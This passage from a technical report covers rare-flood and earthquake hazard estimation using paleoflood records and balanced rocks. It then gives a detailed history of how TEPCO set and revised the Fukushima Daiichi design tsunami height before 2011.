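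The guideline covers floods with yearly probabilities from 1 in 10 down to about 1 in 500. It covers rarer floods only where historical and geological records extend beyond 1,000 years. It excludes rivers whose floods have changed appreciably because of reservoirs, watershed changes or nonstationarity. Its confidence intervals don't account for errors in the perception thresholds, so Harden and colleagues advise analysts to repeat the calculation with other plausible thresholds. In one study that tried 25 combinations, the central estimate changed little but the confidence intervals changed more.

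### Two rivers with opposite results

USGS researchers applied these methods at five sites in *Flood-Frequency Estimation for Very Low Annual Exceedance Probabilities* (2020). On Cherry Creek in Colorado, they added one older flood and a 3,200-year history to the 30 gauged peaks from 1940 to 1969. On the Escalante River in Utah, they had 57 gauged peaks and added seven other floods since 1909, some reconstructed from geological evidence.

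| River and data | Estimated 1,000-year flood (m³/s) | Confidence interval (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry Creek, gauge only | 2,860 | 1,010–44,900 |
| Cherry Creek, with older evidence | 1,370 | 990–1,880 |
| Escalante, gauge only | 216 | 133–532 |
| Escalante, with added floods | 1,240 | 542–5,870 |

Adding the long history at Cherry Creek halved the estimate of the 1,000-year flood and removed most of the uncertainty. The gauge data alone had been almost useless for estimating it, because eight other distributions fitted to the same 30 peaks gave values from 420 to 10,300 cubic metres a second.

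At Escalante, the estimate rose almost sixfold and the interval widened, because the added floods were much larger than the gauged ones and a single smooth curve fits the two groups poorly. But the wider interval better reflects the uncertainty. The gauge-only interval was narrow because the gauge record covered a quiet period on the river, and its upper end, 532 cubic metres a second, was below the bottom of the new interval.

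### Balanced rocks as limits on past shaking

Precariously balanced rocks, which strong shaking would topple, give seismologists an equivalent of the non-exceedance bound. If such a rock has stood for thousands of years, shaking strong enough to almost certainly topple it probably has not occurred there in that time.

*Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks* (Rood, Rood and colleagues, 2020) examines seven such rocks near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Three of the researchers worked for Pacific Gas and Electric, the plant's operator. The site is about 6 kilometres from the Hosgri fault, the main source of earthquake hazard there. The team built three-dimensional models of the rocks from photographs and calculated each rock's chance of toppling at different strengths of shaking. For the most fragile rock, the chance reached 50% at a peak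 acceleration of 0.45 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

The team measured beryllium-10, an isotope that builds up in rock surfaces exposed to cosmic rays, to find out how long the rocks had been so fragile. Their best estimate was that neighbouring blocks fell away and left the rocks in their present shape 21,000 years ago, give or take 2,400 years.

The plant's hazard model contained many alternative curves, each giving the yearly frequency of different levels of shaking. For each curve, the team multiplied the frequency of each level by the rock's chance of toppling at that level and added the results to get a yearly toppling rate, r. The chance of surviving 21,000 years is then exp(−21,000r). The team rejected every curve that gave the rock less than a 5% chance of survival, which corresponds to toppling more often than about once in 7,000 years. The rejected curves carried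 roughly 93% of the model's total weight.

The mean estimate of the 10,000-year shaking fell by 27%, from 1.02 to 0.74 g. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles shrank by 49%, from 0.47–1.51 g to 0.44–0.97 g. When the team varied the rock's age and fragility within their uncertainties, the reduction in the mean ranged from 8% to 51%.

This evidence can only lower an estimate, because the method cannot detect shaking stronger than the model expects. It also has a selection problem, since rocks that toppled are no longer there to study. Suppose that 20 equally fragile rocks once stood at a site, and that each independently had a 5% chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survived would be 64%, so finding a survivor would not be surprising. Rocks at one site go through the same earthquakes, so their survival is less independent than this example assumes, which weakens the objection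 but doesn't remove it.

Rood, Stafford and Rood (2024) used the joint survival of five rocks near the southern San Andreas fault to reweight the hazard curves instead of rejecting curves at a cut-off. The estimate of 10,000-year shaking fell by 65% and its uncertainty range by 72%. Imperial College London's *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for LA* presents this as a more precise forecast. The researchers also concluded that such a large mismatch between the rocks and the hazard model called for re-examining the model's earthquake sources and its predictions of shaking.

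### Changed rivers, missing floods and chosen sites

A record of several thousand years includes climates and river channels that no longer exist. Harden and colleagues accept that such a record may be a poor guide to the next decade if storm frequency has changed, though it could suit a nuclear waste repository that must last for millennia. They also cite Greenbaum and colleagues, who reply that changes in climate and land use affect all flood data, including gauge records. To limit the effect of channel changes, researchers usually work in bedrock canyons or on reaches that people have altered little.

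The climate objection can also support higher estimates. Blöschl, Kiss and colleagues (2020) found in *Current European flood-rich period exceptional compared with past 500 years* that recent decades were among the most flood-rich of those 500 years, so a long-term average could understate the present risk. On the Lower Rhine, at least 12 floods in 8,000 years probably exceeded present levels, according to Terra Daily's account of a 2025 study. An analyst who discards these floods has to explain why the modern river could not produce similar ones.

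Old evidence also consists mostly of large events, because small ones leave no trace. The likelihood already allows for this by counting the other years as below the threshold. But the estimate will be too low if a large flood left no trace, or if its trace has since disappeared. If one more flood had crossed the mill's doorstep without anyone recording it, the correct estimate of the 1,000-year level would be 5.9 metres instead of 5.5. Checking several sites at different heights reduces the risk of missing a flood. Lucas and colleagues instead treat the threshold as uncertain, and found that ignoring this uncertainty makes the flood estimates look more precise than they are.

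The choice of site can bias the estimate in the other direction. Suppose ten rivers flood independently and each has a 450-year history. The chance that a particular river had a 1,000-year flood in that time is 36%, but the chance that at least one of the ten did is 99%. Researchers who study only a river that had such a flood, and count one in 450 years, will overestimate its frequency by more than a factor of two.

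The starting date of the record causes a similar error. USGS lists earlier estimates of the 100-year flood on the Escalante made by adding the same four large floods to the gauge record. The estimate was 629 cubic metres a second when the period started in 1909, but 481 when it started in 1875, because these were known to be the largest floods since settlement began. Another study added nine older floods, extended the period to about 1,500 years and used a different fitting method, which gave 371. The gauge record alone had given 193, so adding old floods still raised the estimate substantially, even with the earlier starting dates. To limit such errors, analysts can start the period at a date that does not depend on a flood, and survey whole reaches, including places without deposits. For critical infrastructure, Harden and colleagues recommend 8 to 20 sites and a formal panel of independent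 reviewers.

Errors in the estimated sizes of old floods can cancel the benefit of a longer record. Reinders and Muñoz (2021), in *Improvements to Flood Frequency Analysis on Alluvial Rivers Using Paleoflood Data*, tested this with simulated rivers with known flood frequencies. Adding as many as 50 old floods improved the estimate of the shape parameter if the flood sizes were accurate enough, but large errors could make the results worse. The study was aimed at lowland rivers, where sediments in abandoned bends typically give flows with errors of 10 to 30%.

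In 2026 the US National Academies proposed a national centre to bring together geological records of extreme events, which it considered underused. Writing in the earth-science magazine Eos, Muñoz supported the idea but argued that the records' poor quality was a more basic obstacle than the lack of synthesis. By his estimate, a flood record helps only if its errors are about 20% or less, and most existing records of past hazards fall short of the top standard. The 2003 estimate for Lees Ferry, with an error of 14%, is within the 20% limit. In 2019 the official USGS file still listed the 1938 figure, which is 43% higher.

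## The tsunami height used at Fukushima Daiichi, 1966 to 2011

In March 2011 the licence for Fukushima Daiichi still gave the design tsunami as 3.122 metres, the height TEPCO had submitted in 1966. By then TEPCO had calculated several higher levels, including 15.7 metres on one part of the site. The company modified the plant in response to some of these results and set others aside for further study.

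All heights in this section are above Onahama Peil (O.P.), a reference level 0.727 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. Most come from TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) and the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), cited at the beginning.

| Year | Tsunami source assumed | Height at the shore | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chile 1960, as measured at Onahama | 3.122 m | Original design |
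| 1994 | Chile 1960, recalculated | 3.5 m | None |
| 2002 | 1938 earthquake off Fukushima | 5.7 m | Raised pump motors, sealed openings |
| 2007 | Sources from two prefectures' disaster plans | 4.7 m and about 5 m | None |
| 2008 | 1896 Sanriku earthquake, moved to the trench off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m | Asked engineers' society to study it |
| 2008 | Jogan earthquake of 869 | 8.7–9.2 m | Same request, plus a deposit survey |
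| 2009 | 1938 earthquake, with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Modified pumps again |

### The licence height and the lowered bluff

The Chilean tsunami of May 1960 raised the water to 3.122 metres at Onahama, a port about 50 kilometres south of the site. Japan had no specific tsunami guideline at the time, so TEPCO adopted this level, the highest on record in the area. A former employee recalled that the engineers expected only small tsunamis from nearby earthquakes. They knew of no large earthquake off Fukushima, and its straight coast lacks the inlets that amplify tsunamis further north.

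The Daiichi figure included no allowance for a higher tide. The tsunami accounted for 2.2 metres of it, so the tide would have added only about 0.9 metres. TEPCO later added the same 2.2 metres to the average high tide for some units at Fukushima Daini, its second plant, 12 kilometres to the south, and obtained about 3.7 metres. According to the IAEA, the Daiichi figure also included no allowance for extreme events missing from a few centuries of records.

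The site was a bluff about 30 metres high. TEPCO cut it down to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres for Units 5 and 6, and placed the seawater pumps at 4 metres. The top of the bluff was crumbly sandstone, and the engineers wanted the reactor buildings to stand on firm mudstone 4 metres below O.P. With foundations at that depth, a ground level of 10 metres suited the building entrances. A lower site also made it cheaper to pump cooling water up from the sea and easier to bring in equipment by ship.

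A 1971 article in a Japanese civil engineering journal explained that a ground level of 10 metres for the main buildings gave the lowest total cost for excavating the site, the foundations and the access road. The IAEA considers the cost of supplying cooling water the main reason for the choice, given the assumption that floods posed no danger. With a design tsunami of 3.122 metres, the main buildings appeared to have almost 7 metres to spare, but the pumps had less than 0.9 metres.

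### Onagawa's higher ground

Tohoku Electric Power Company faced a similar decision at Onagawa, about 120 kilometres to the north. In 1968 a committee of its civil engineers interviewed local people and concluded from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 that the likely maximum tsunami height was about 3 metres. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, the committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611. The committee did not know how high either had been at Onagawa, but it set the ground level at 14.8 metres.

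Onagawa's official design basis was initially as low as Fukushima Daiichi's. The permit for its first reactor gave a tsunami height of only 2 to 3 metres, taken from published accounts. A simulation of the 1611 tsunami raised this to 9.1 metres in 1987, and another calculation raised it to 13.6 metres in 2002. Both heights, and the 2011 tsunami itself, were below the ground level chosen in 1968.

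Geography explains part of the difference. Onagawa lies on a coast of V-shaped inlets that amplify tsunamis, and people there remembered two destructive ones. Its planners had more reason than TEPCO's to expect a large tsunami, but they also allowed for older tsunamis that they could not measure.

TEPCO concludes that the ground at Fukushima Daiichi was not unusually low, because its buildings there stood 3.9 metres above the tsunami height calculated in 2009, whereas Onagawa's stood 1.2 metres above the height calculated for that plant. This comparison is valid only if the calculated heights were equally reliable. Both came from the same method, but it depended on past earthquakes, and the record of large tsunamis was much better near Onagawa.

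### How the 2002 method chose its earthquakes

The first reassessment came after a tsunami devastated the island of Okushiri, off Hokkaido, in July 1993. The government told nuclear operators to check their plants, and TEPCO reported a height of 3.5 metres in March 1994, with the Chilean tsunami still the largest. Citing the 1990 study of sand on the Sendai Plain, TEPCO also concluded that the Jogan tsunami had probably been no larger than the one in 1611. The IAEA states that nobody reassessed the tsunami hazard between 1966 and 2002, and omits the 1994 result from its list.

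In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published a method for estimating tsunami heights that became the standard for Japanese nuclear plants. Analysts started with standard earthquake sources, each representing the largest known tsunami in its zone. They checked that a simulation of each earthquake reproduced the recorded heights. Then they varied the fault's position, depth, direction and slope within set limits and simulated the tsunami each time. The design tsunami was the simulated tsunami that reached the highest level at the plant, and it had to exceed every tsunami on record there.

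TEPCO ran 145 simulations with sources in eight zones. The highest water level, 5.7 metres, came from simulating the 1938 earthquake off Fukushima. The IAEA gives the earthquake's magnitude as 7.9, which TEPCO rounded up to 8, while Synolakis and Kânoğlu describe the source as about magnitude 7.5.

None of the eight zones included the stretch of the Japan Trench directly off Fukushima, because no large earthquake was on record there. The 1896 earthquake had also broken the plate boundary near the trench, but it belonged to a zone more than 100 kilometres further north, and the permitted variations did not move it to Fukushima. That left the much smaller earthquake of 1938 as the worst case for the plant. The belief that the plates off Fukushima were only weakly locked gave a physical reason for the omission, but the record was too short to test that belief.

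The method's safety margin also depended on the historical record. According to TEPCO, the design tsunami was on average about twice as high as the largest recorded tsunami near a site, and several of its employees thought this left plenty of room for error. But doubling a recorded height gives a safe design only if the record includes an event close to the largest possible. At Fukushima Daiichi, the design height of 5.7 metres was 1.8 times the level measured in 1960.

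Synolakis and Kânoğlu criticise the method for giving no guidance on coasts without a known nearby source. They argue that the best practice for a nuclear plant is to assume that the largest earthquake inferred for a region could occur anywhere along the coast. They also find it inconceivable that plants so close together had different design earthquakes.

In March 2011 the Associated Press reported that TEPCO's engineers had left out all earthquakes before 1896. TEPCO's records contradict this, since the company also simulated the 1611 tsunami in 1994 and 2002 and found that it gave lower water levels. The same article quotes a 2007 paper by two TEPCO employees and three other researchers, who warned that tsunami records from before 1896 could be unreliable and recommended excluding any that appeared unreliable. Excluding such records makes sense when checking a simulation against individual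 measurements, but doing so when choosing which earthquakes to consider would shorten the record and could remove its largest events.

After the 2002 result, TEPCO raised the pump motors by 20 centimetres and sealed openings in buildings. The pumps stood on ground 1.7 metres below the new tsunami level, and the IAEA could not establish whether the work protected all the equipment the pumps needed. TEPCO reports that the government approved the assessment in March 2002, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) states that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), neither reviewed the analysis nor updated the licence.

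Disaster plans from two prefectures seemed to confirm the figure a few years later. TEPCO obtained about 5 metres using Fukushima prefecture's tsunami source and 4.7 metres using Ibaraki's. But the prefectures had also modelled historical tsunamis, so their agreement with the JSCE method was not independent evidence that larger ones were impossible. In February 2009 TEPCO repeated its own calculation with better seabed and tide data, obtained 6.1 metres and modified the pump motors' seals. At a conference in November 2010, one of its engineers still presented a maximum of 5.7 metres, made up of a 4.4-metre tsunami and 1.3 metres of tide.

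### The government assessment of July 2002

On 31 July 2002, five months after the JSCE method appeared, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion reached a different conclusion about the trench. It stated that an earthquake like that of 1896, with a magnitude of about 8.2, could occur anywhere along the trench from northern Sanriku to Boso, east of Tokyo, including the stretch off Fukushima.

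The headquarters counted three such earthquakes in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, or one every 133 years on average. At that rate, the chance of one somewhere along the trench in the next 30 years was about 20%. A single earthquake would break only about a quarter of the trench, so for any particular stretch the average interval was about 530 years and the 30-year chance was about 6%.

A yearly probability of 1 in 530 is about 19 times the common nuclear target of 1 in 10,000. Even if only one in ten of these earthquakes sent water above the plant's ground level of 10 metres, the yearly probability of flooding would be 1 in 5,300, still above the target. The estimate was uncertain because it rested on three events and on the assumption that the whole trench behaved alike. But it allowed for an earthquake off Fukushima even though none had been recorded there.

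TEPCO objected mainly that the assessment provided no wave source model for the trench off Fukushima, meaning a description of the fault's position, size and slip from which to calculate a tsunami. The company also noted that another government body had not adopted the assessment. In January 2006 a committee of the Central Disaster Prevention Council limited its planning to earthquakes known to have recurred, which excluded the trench off Fukushima and the Jogan earthquake. Such a limit may be reasonable for general disaster planning, which has to set priorities for a whole region, but a nuclear plant must withstand much rarer events.

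The JSCE considered the headquarters' assessment separately, as part of a probabilistic method that it developed from 2003 to 2005 using a poll of experts. In July 2006 TEPCO presented a trial of this method for Fukushima. The trial put the yearly probability of a tsunami above 10 metres at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. According to the IAEA, TEPCO did not regard this as the actual frequency.

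This result was at least 100 times lower than the headquarters' frequency for large earthquakes on the trench off Fukushima. Both figures could be right if hardly any of those earthquakes produced a tsunami above 10 metres. TEPCO had not yet calculated how high a tsunami from that part of the trench would be.

### The 2006 guideline and its review of existing plants

In September 2006, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission revised its guide to earthquake design. The new guide required a plant's safety functions to survive even an extremely rare tsunami, if it was reasonable to expect one. It did not define "extremely rare" or explain how to choose the tsunami. NISA then ordered operators to compare existing plants with the guide, a process called a back-check. According to the IAEA, back-checks covered only specific hazards or issues, and no Japanese rule before the 2011 accident required operators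 to reassess all of a site's hazards after licensing.

The tsunami part of this review moved slowly. In July 2007 an earthquake shook TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, on the opposite coast, more strongly than the plant's design allowed for. The government asked for the lessons from the earthquake to be included in the back-checks, which meant more surveys and analysis. TEPCO's interim report on Fukushima, submitted in March 2008, dealt with shaking and left tsunamis to a final report. *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* (Miyasaka, 2021) dates the interim report to March 2009 instead.

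TEPCO attributes the later delays to a shortage of specialists, limited survey equipment and slow government reviews. In December 2010 its internal schedule had the final report due between fiscal 2011 and about fiscal 2015, and TEPCO had not announced a date.

### Two calculations in 2008

TEPCO's civil engineers had to decide how the final report should treat the headquarters' assessment. Since the assessment did not include a wave source model, they used the magnitude 8.3 model of the 1896 earthquake and moved it south to the trench off Fukushima. They had the results by June 2008.

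The second calculation concerned the Jogan earthquake. In October 2008 TEPCO received a draft of the paper by Kenji Satake's group, and in December it calculated the tsunami at its plants from the two model earthquakes that had fitted the sand best. The IAEA gives these results for Fukushima Daiichi:

| Location | 1896 source moved to Fukushima | Jogan source |
|---|---|---|
| Shore at Units 1 to 4 (ground at 4 m) | 8.4–9.3 m | 8.7 m |
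| Shore at Units 5 and 6 | 10.2 m | 9.1–9.2 m |
| Northern part of the site (ground at 13 m) | 13.7 m | No flooding |
| Southern part of the site (ground at 10 m) | 15.7 m | No flooding |

The two calculations date from the same year and give similar heights at the shore, but only the first put water around the main buildings, up to 5.7 metres deep on the south side. In the second, the Jogan tsunami would have covered the ground at the seawater pumps with more than 4 metres of water. TEPCO's report gives a range of 7.8 to 8.9 metres for the Jogan calculation, covering both its Fukushima plants. The top of that range is slightly lower than the IAEA's highest figure, and neither report explains the difference.

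The Jogan result was closer to a minimum than a worst case, because Satake's models used earthquakes only large enough to explain the sand deposits. The earthquake's magnitude was later revised to 8.6, which made the modelled waves almost 80% higher off the coast and would probably have raised the estimated water level at the plant above 10 metres.

The first calculation's 15.7 metres was close to the height the water reached in 2011. TEPCO estimates that the tsunami was 13.1 metres high at the shore and that the water around Units 1 to 4 reached 11.5 to 15.5 metres, with higher marks in a few places. Some of this agreement is coincidence, because the 2011 earthquake was far larger than the one in the calculation, and waves from different parts of the rupture arrived at Fukushima Daiichi together. They did not combine in the same way at Fukushima Daini, where the tsunami was about 9 metres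 high.

### Referral to the engineers' society

On 10 June 2008 the civil engineers presented the first calculation to Sakae Muto, TEPCO's deputy chief nuclear officer, and Masao Yoshida, who headed the department responsible for tsunami assessments. Of the outside experts they had consulted before the meeting, one thought the back-check should include an earthquake on the trench off Fukushima because nobody could rule it out, and another called it a difficult question. The managers asked for more detail on the hazard and on ways to reduce the height of the water.

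The engineers returned on 31 July with a rough proposal for an offshore breakwater. They estimated that it would cost several tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. It would lower the water at the seawater pumps by only 1 or 2 metres. A longer breakwater would greatly reduce the flooding around the buildings, where a wall of several metres could hold back the remaining water. The engineers also warned that a breakwater might reflect larger waves towards neighbouring communities.

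Muto and Yoshida decided that TEPCO would ask the JSCE to study earthquakes along the trench and would keep using the 2002 method until the study was finished. They considered that method conservative and the headquarters' assessment too vague to give a tsunami height. TEPCO maintains that it would have protected the plant against whatever tsunami the society specified. In 2011 a company spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the 2008 analysis had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models".

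The lack of an agreed model was a problem, but the plant still needed a design height while experts worked to agree on one. By keeping the 2002 method, TEPCO in effect continued to assume that no large earthquake would occur on the trench off Fukushima. The engineers' own choice of model was reasonable, because the headquarters had said that an earthquake like the one in 1896 could happen there. A breakwater approved in July 2008 would still have been unfinished in March 2011, but the IAEA criticized TEPCO for not taking interim protective measures either.

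The study was slow to begin. TEPCO explained the subject to the society's tsunami subcommittee in February 2009 and formally requested the study in June, adding the Jogan earthquake to the request. The society planned the work for fiscal years 2009 to 2011, so it would have ended in March 2012. In August 2010 TEPCO also set up an internal group to examine ways to reduce the effects of a tsunami.

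### TEPCO's search for tsunami deposits

In his draft, Satake called for surveys along the Fukushima coast to determine the size and position of the Jogan earthquake. In October 2008 a member of the earthquake headquarters also suggested a survey to TEPCO, for a different reason. He advised that the company could either take countermeasures or disregard the headquarters' assessment, but that it would need positive evidence to disregard it. A survey of deposits could provide that evidence by showing that no such tsunami had reached Fukushima.

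TEPCO carried out its survey between November 2009 and March 2010, according to its timeline, *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*. The team drilled at five places and found tsunami sand at the two north of the plant but not at the three to the south, between Tomioka and Iwaki. TEPCO reports deposits from the Jogan tsunami up to an altitude of about 4 metres. The IAEA puts the sand half a metre below the surface at one place and 3 to 4 metres below it at the other, so one report may have confused depth with altitude.

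The company concluded that these findings did not match Satake's model and that the source needed more research. But the sites with no tsunami layer were weak evidence against a large tsunami. If a large tsunami leaves a recognisable layer at 3 in 10 sites, as in the earlier example of a rocky coast, finding nothing at three independent sites lowers a 50% probability that one occurred only to about 26%. Synolakis and Kânoğlu quote a Japanese seismologist as saying that there was naturally no record of tsunami damage at the plant's location, because a high cliff had stood there.

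By contrast, the sand to the north and the Jogan sand already known from Ukedo were direct evidence of a large tsunami on the same coast. In January 2011, TEPCO submitted a paper on its own survey, and it presented the paper in May, two months after the disaster.

### Okamura's objections in June 2009

While the JSCE was taking up the question, Yukinobu Okamura of AIST raised it with the regulator. He belonged to an expert panel that reviewed TEPCO's interim report for NISA. At the panel's meeting on 24 June 2009, he asked why the report did not mention the Jogan earthquake.

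TEPCO's representatives answered that the 1938 earthquake was a suitable basis for the design. According to Miyasaka, they added that the Jogan earthquake had left little sign of damage and that they regarded its tsunami as a research topic. Okamura replied that surveys by AIST and Tohoku University had found the tsunami's deposits as far south as the Joban coast, which includes southern Fukushima. He therefore wanted TEPCO to consider an earthquake source that extended further south. "I find it unacceptable," he told the panel (Kageyama 2012, *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late*).

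NISA's officials pointed out that the interim report dealt only with shaking and that the final report would cover tsunamis. This was procedurally correct, but the final report had no date. On 21 July NISA accepted the interim report and added that operators should take appropriate measures as research on the Jogan earthquake progressed. The Nuclear Safety Commission endorsed the assessment in November.

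TEPCO says it gave NISA the results of its Jogan calculation at meetings on 28 August and 7 September 2009. It says the agency replied that the back-check did not formally have to include the Jogan tsunami but should ideally address safety against it. TEPCO does not mention showing NISA the 15.7-metre result at those meetings. The Carnegie Endowment says the agency learned of the 2008 simulations only in March 2011, which conflicts with TEPCO's account of the Jogan calculation.

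### The meetings of March 2011

By early 2011 the earthquake headquarters was about to publish a new evaluation of the whole Japan Trench, including the Jogan earthquake. Okamura says publication was planned for April. On 3 March, officials from the science ministry, which oversees the headquarters, described the changes to several electricity companies. TEPCO's staff accepted that the Jogan tsunami had happened, but they did not want to suggest that researchers had settled the earthquake's position and size, or knew whether it had recurred in the same place.

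NISA asked to hear about that meeting and about TEPCO's tsunami work, and they met on 7 March. TEPCO brought a three-page paper stamped "handle with care" and, by its own account, explained both calculations from 2008. Synolakis and Kânoğlu instead write that TEPCO reported its 6.1-metre result that day. Kageyama, whose news agency obtained the paper, describes a diagram of TEPCO's accepted maximum and two more showing that a higher tsunami was possible. His description supports TEPCO's account. The highest figure he reports, about 10 metres, matches the calculated level at the shore rather than the 15.7 metres on the south side of the site.

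The paper promised a review of tsunami preparations at all TEPCO's plants by mid-April and a new assessment of Fukushima by October. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed NISA's earthquake-safety section, recalled first seeing the estimates at the meeting, which lasted 30 or 40 minutes. He said he had told TEPCO that it needed to respond quickly if the numbers were true. TEPCO noted that NISA ordered no immediate action, although NISA officials had said they might issue a directive once the headquarters published its evaluation.

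The tsunami struck four days later. Okamura believes that publishing the Jogan evaluation earlier might have reduced the damage somewhat. Local governments had probably found it hard to act before the headquarters made its conclusions official, and in April they would still have needed time to prepare.

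## Whether the Fukushima tsunami was foreseeable

TEPCO calculated a water level of 15.7 metres almost three years before the tsunami, and people have argued since 2011 about what the company should have done in response. They often mix three issues: whether anyone could have foreseen a tsunami above the 10-metre ground at Units 1 to 4, whether the evidence was strong enough to oblige TEPCO or the government to act, and whether action would have prevented the accident. Japanese courts have disagreed partly because their rulings depended on different issues.

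### A tsunami above 10 metres

Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that TEPCO and its regulator had ample warning. A 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis gave the Jogan tsunami one of the highest ratings for Japan and cited 19 studies published between 1868 and 1969. This contradicts the claim, common after the accident, that nobody had documented the Jogan tsunami until 2001. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami had also flooded the pumps of a nuclear plant at Kalpakkam, India, so operators knew such flooding could happen.

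The Carnegie Endowment is more cautious, calling it "conceivable" that TEPCO and the regulator would have predicted a massive tsunami if they had followed international practice. It is more confident that an upgraded plant would have survived one.

TEPCO argues in its defence that the earthquake sources it modelled were hypothetical, because no earthquake like that of 1896 had been recorded off Fukushima. According to the Tokyo High Court's 2025 judgment, TEPCO engineers told Sakae Muto, the deputy chief nuclear officer, in June 2008 that there was probably no seismological basis for using the 1896 fault model. The Jogan earthquake had left physical evidence, but TEPCO calculated that its tsunami would have flooded only the lower ground at the pumps. The 2011 earthquake was also larger than any of the modelled earthquakes, with about 11 times the seismic moment of the magnitude 8.3 source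 that gave the 15.7-metre result.

The last point is a good defence against the charge that TEPCO should have foreseen a magnitude 9 earthquake. But the plant needed protection from flooding, and in TEPCO's own calculation a much smaller earthquake put 5.7 metres of water around the buildings. A tsunami above 10 metres was therefore foreseeable as a possibility. It is harder to say how likely such a tsunami had to be before TEPCO was obliged to act.

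### Evidence strong enough to require action

The government's 2002 assessment, which allowed for a large earthquake anywhere along the trench, had weaknesses. According to the Courts of Japan text, disaster-planning officials in the Cabinet Office objected before it was published. They argued that there was no guarantee that areas without past earthquakes would behave like areas with them, and that large investments based on that assumption needed careful discussion. They would have preferred to hold the assessment back, but settled for a warning in its preface about the shortage of data on past earthquakes.

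In March 2003 the earthquake headquarters graded the reliability of its own forecasts from A (high) to D (low). The forecast for the trench received an A for magnitude but a C ("somewhat low") for location and probability. Only five of the 18 forecast earthquakes received a C for location. The count of three past earthquakes was also uncertain. Committee members had disagreed about where the 1611 earthquake happened, and one had suggested a source off Hokkaido but withdrew the idea in 2003.

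A low grade meant the probability could be too high or too low, and the headquarters' figure of about 1 in 530 a year off Fukushima was far above the usual nuclear target. Many experts also took the assessment seriously. In a 2004 survey, seismologists gave an average weight of 60% to the view that such earthquakes could occur anywhere along the trench, and 40% to the view that they did not occur off Fukushima.

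The engineers who briefed Muto thought TEPCO had to include the assessment in its safety review. They could not rule it out scientifically, and experts who would review TEPCO's work for the regulator wanted it included. According to the briefing papers, two other operators, Japan Atomic Power and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, were basing their responses on the assessment. Tohoku Electric planned to ask experts to support leaving it out. Yuichi Kaido (2019), a lawyer for the accident's victims, reports that Japan Atomic Power took tsunami measures at its Tokai No. 2 plant based on the assessment.

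TEPCO's best numerical defence was a December 2004 study by its consultants, which gave equal weight to the two views of the trench and put the yearly probability of a 10-metre tsunami at Unit 4 slightly below 1 in 100,000. Such a low figure is hard to believe given the headquarters' rate and the 2008 calculation, although that calculation used the fault position with the greatest effect on the plant. The High Court found that this probabilistic method was not ready for practical use before the accident.

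NISA and TEPCO had put off Okamura's objections about the Jogan earthquake. He has argued that a bolder claim without evidence would have been ignored. This is a reasonable defence of scientists who did not warn of a magnitude 9 earthquake, but it does less to excuse TEPCO, because the warning Okamura did give was based on evidence from sand deposits.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they did in 2008. TEPCO's managers had other hazards to consider, including the shaking that had just exceeded the design of their Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. A fair test is whether the decision to wait would look reasonable if no tsunami had come. If the yearly chance of a flood around the buildings was 1 in 1,000, waiting for the engineers' society from July 2008 to March 2012 would have carried a risk of about 1 in 270. A flood in that period would have been very unlikely, but TEPCO would still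 have been accepting ten times the usual target risk for almost four years, without interim protection.

According to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, the investigation commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, called the accident a "manmade disaster" in 2012 and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It also criticised TEPCO for its handling of a predicted station blackout caused by flooding. This criticism is less vulnerable to hindsight bias because it concerns a known weakness of the plant and does not depend on the exact height of the wave.

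### A decision under uncertainty

Expected loss gives a rough way to decide how much evidence is enough. It is the yearly probability of a flood, times the chance that the model behind that probability is right, times the damage. The Tokyo District Court later put TEPCO's losses at 13.321 trillion yen, made up of 1.615 trillion for decommissioning and contaminated water, 7.083 trillion for compensation and 4.623 trillion for decontamination and storage. The table rounds the total to 13 trillion yen. It assumes that the risk is zero if the model is wrong, and that the plant would have run for another 20 years.

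| Yearly flood probability if the model is right | Chance that the model is right | Expected loss per year | Expected loss over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 13 billion yen | 260 billion yen |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 7.8 billion yen | 156 billion yen |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1.3 billion yen | 26 billion yen |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 0.13 billion yen | 2.6 billion yen |

The 1 in 1,000 figure corresponds to the headquarters' rate if about half of the large earthquakes off Fukushima flooded the buildings. The 60% figure comes from the survey of seismologists, and the last row comes from the 2004 study.

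TEPCO's engineers expected an offshore breakwater to cost several tens of billions of yen. If a breakwater and wall together cost 50 billion yen and prevented all the damage, they would be worth building only if the model had at least a 19% chance of being right. If waterproofing the buildings, or putting air-cooled generators on higher ground, cost 5 billion yen and prevented only half of the expected damage, it would be worth doing if that chance were about 4% or more. A manager who gave the 2002 assessment a 10% chance of being right could reject the breakwater and wall and still have good reason to order the cheaper work. With the probability from the 2004 study, neither option would be worth its cost.

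Shutting the plant down is much harder to justify in this way. If the plant's 4.7 gigawatts of capacity ran 70% of the time, and replacement electricity cost 5 yen more per kilowatt-hour, a shutdown would cost about 144 billion yen a year. That is 11 times the expected loss, even if the model were certain to be right.

Past accidents provide a check that does not depend on any tsunami model. The Carnegie Endowment counts two major releases of radiation up to 2012, or about one per 7,500 years of reactor operation. Excluding Fukushima, the rate is about one per 15,000, which gives a six-reactor plant roughly a 1 in 2,500 chance of a major release each year from all causes. Reactor designs and sites vary too much for this to be a good estimate for Fukushima Daiichi, but it suggests that a risk near 1 in 1,000 was not implausibly high.

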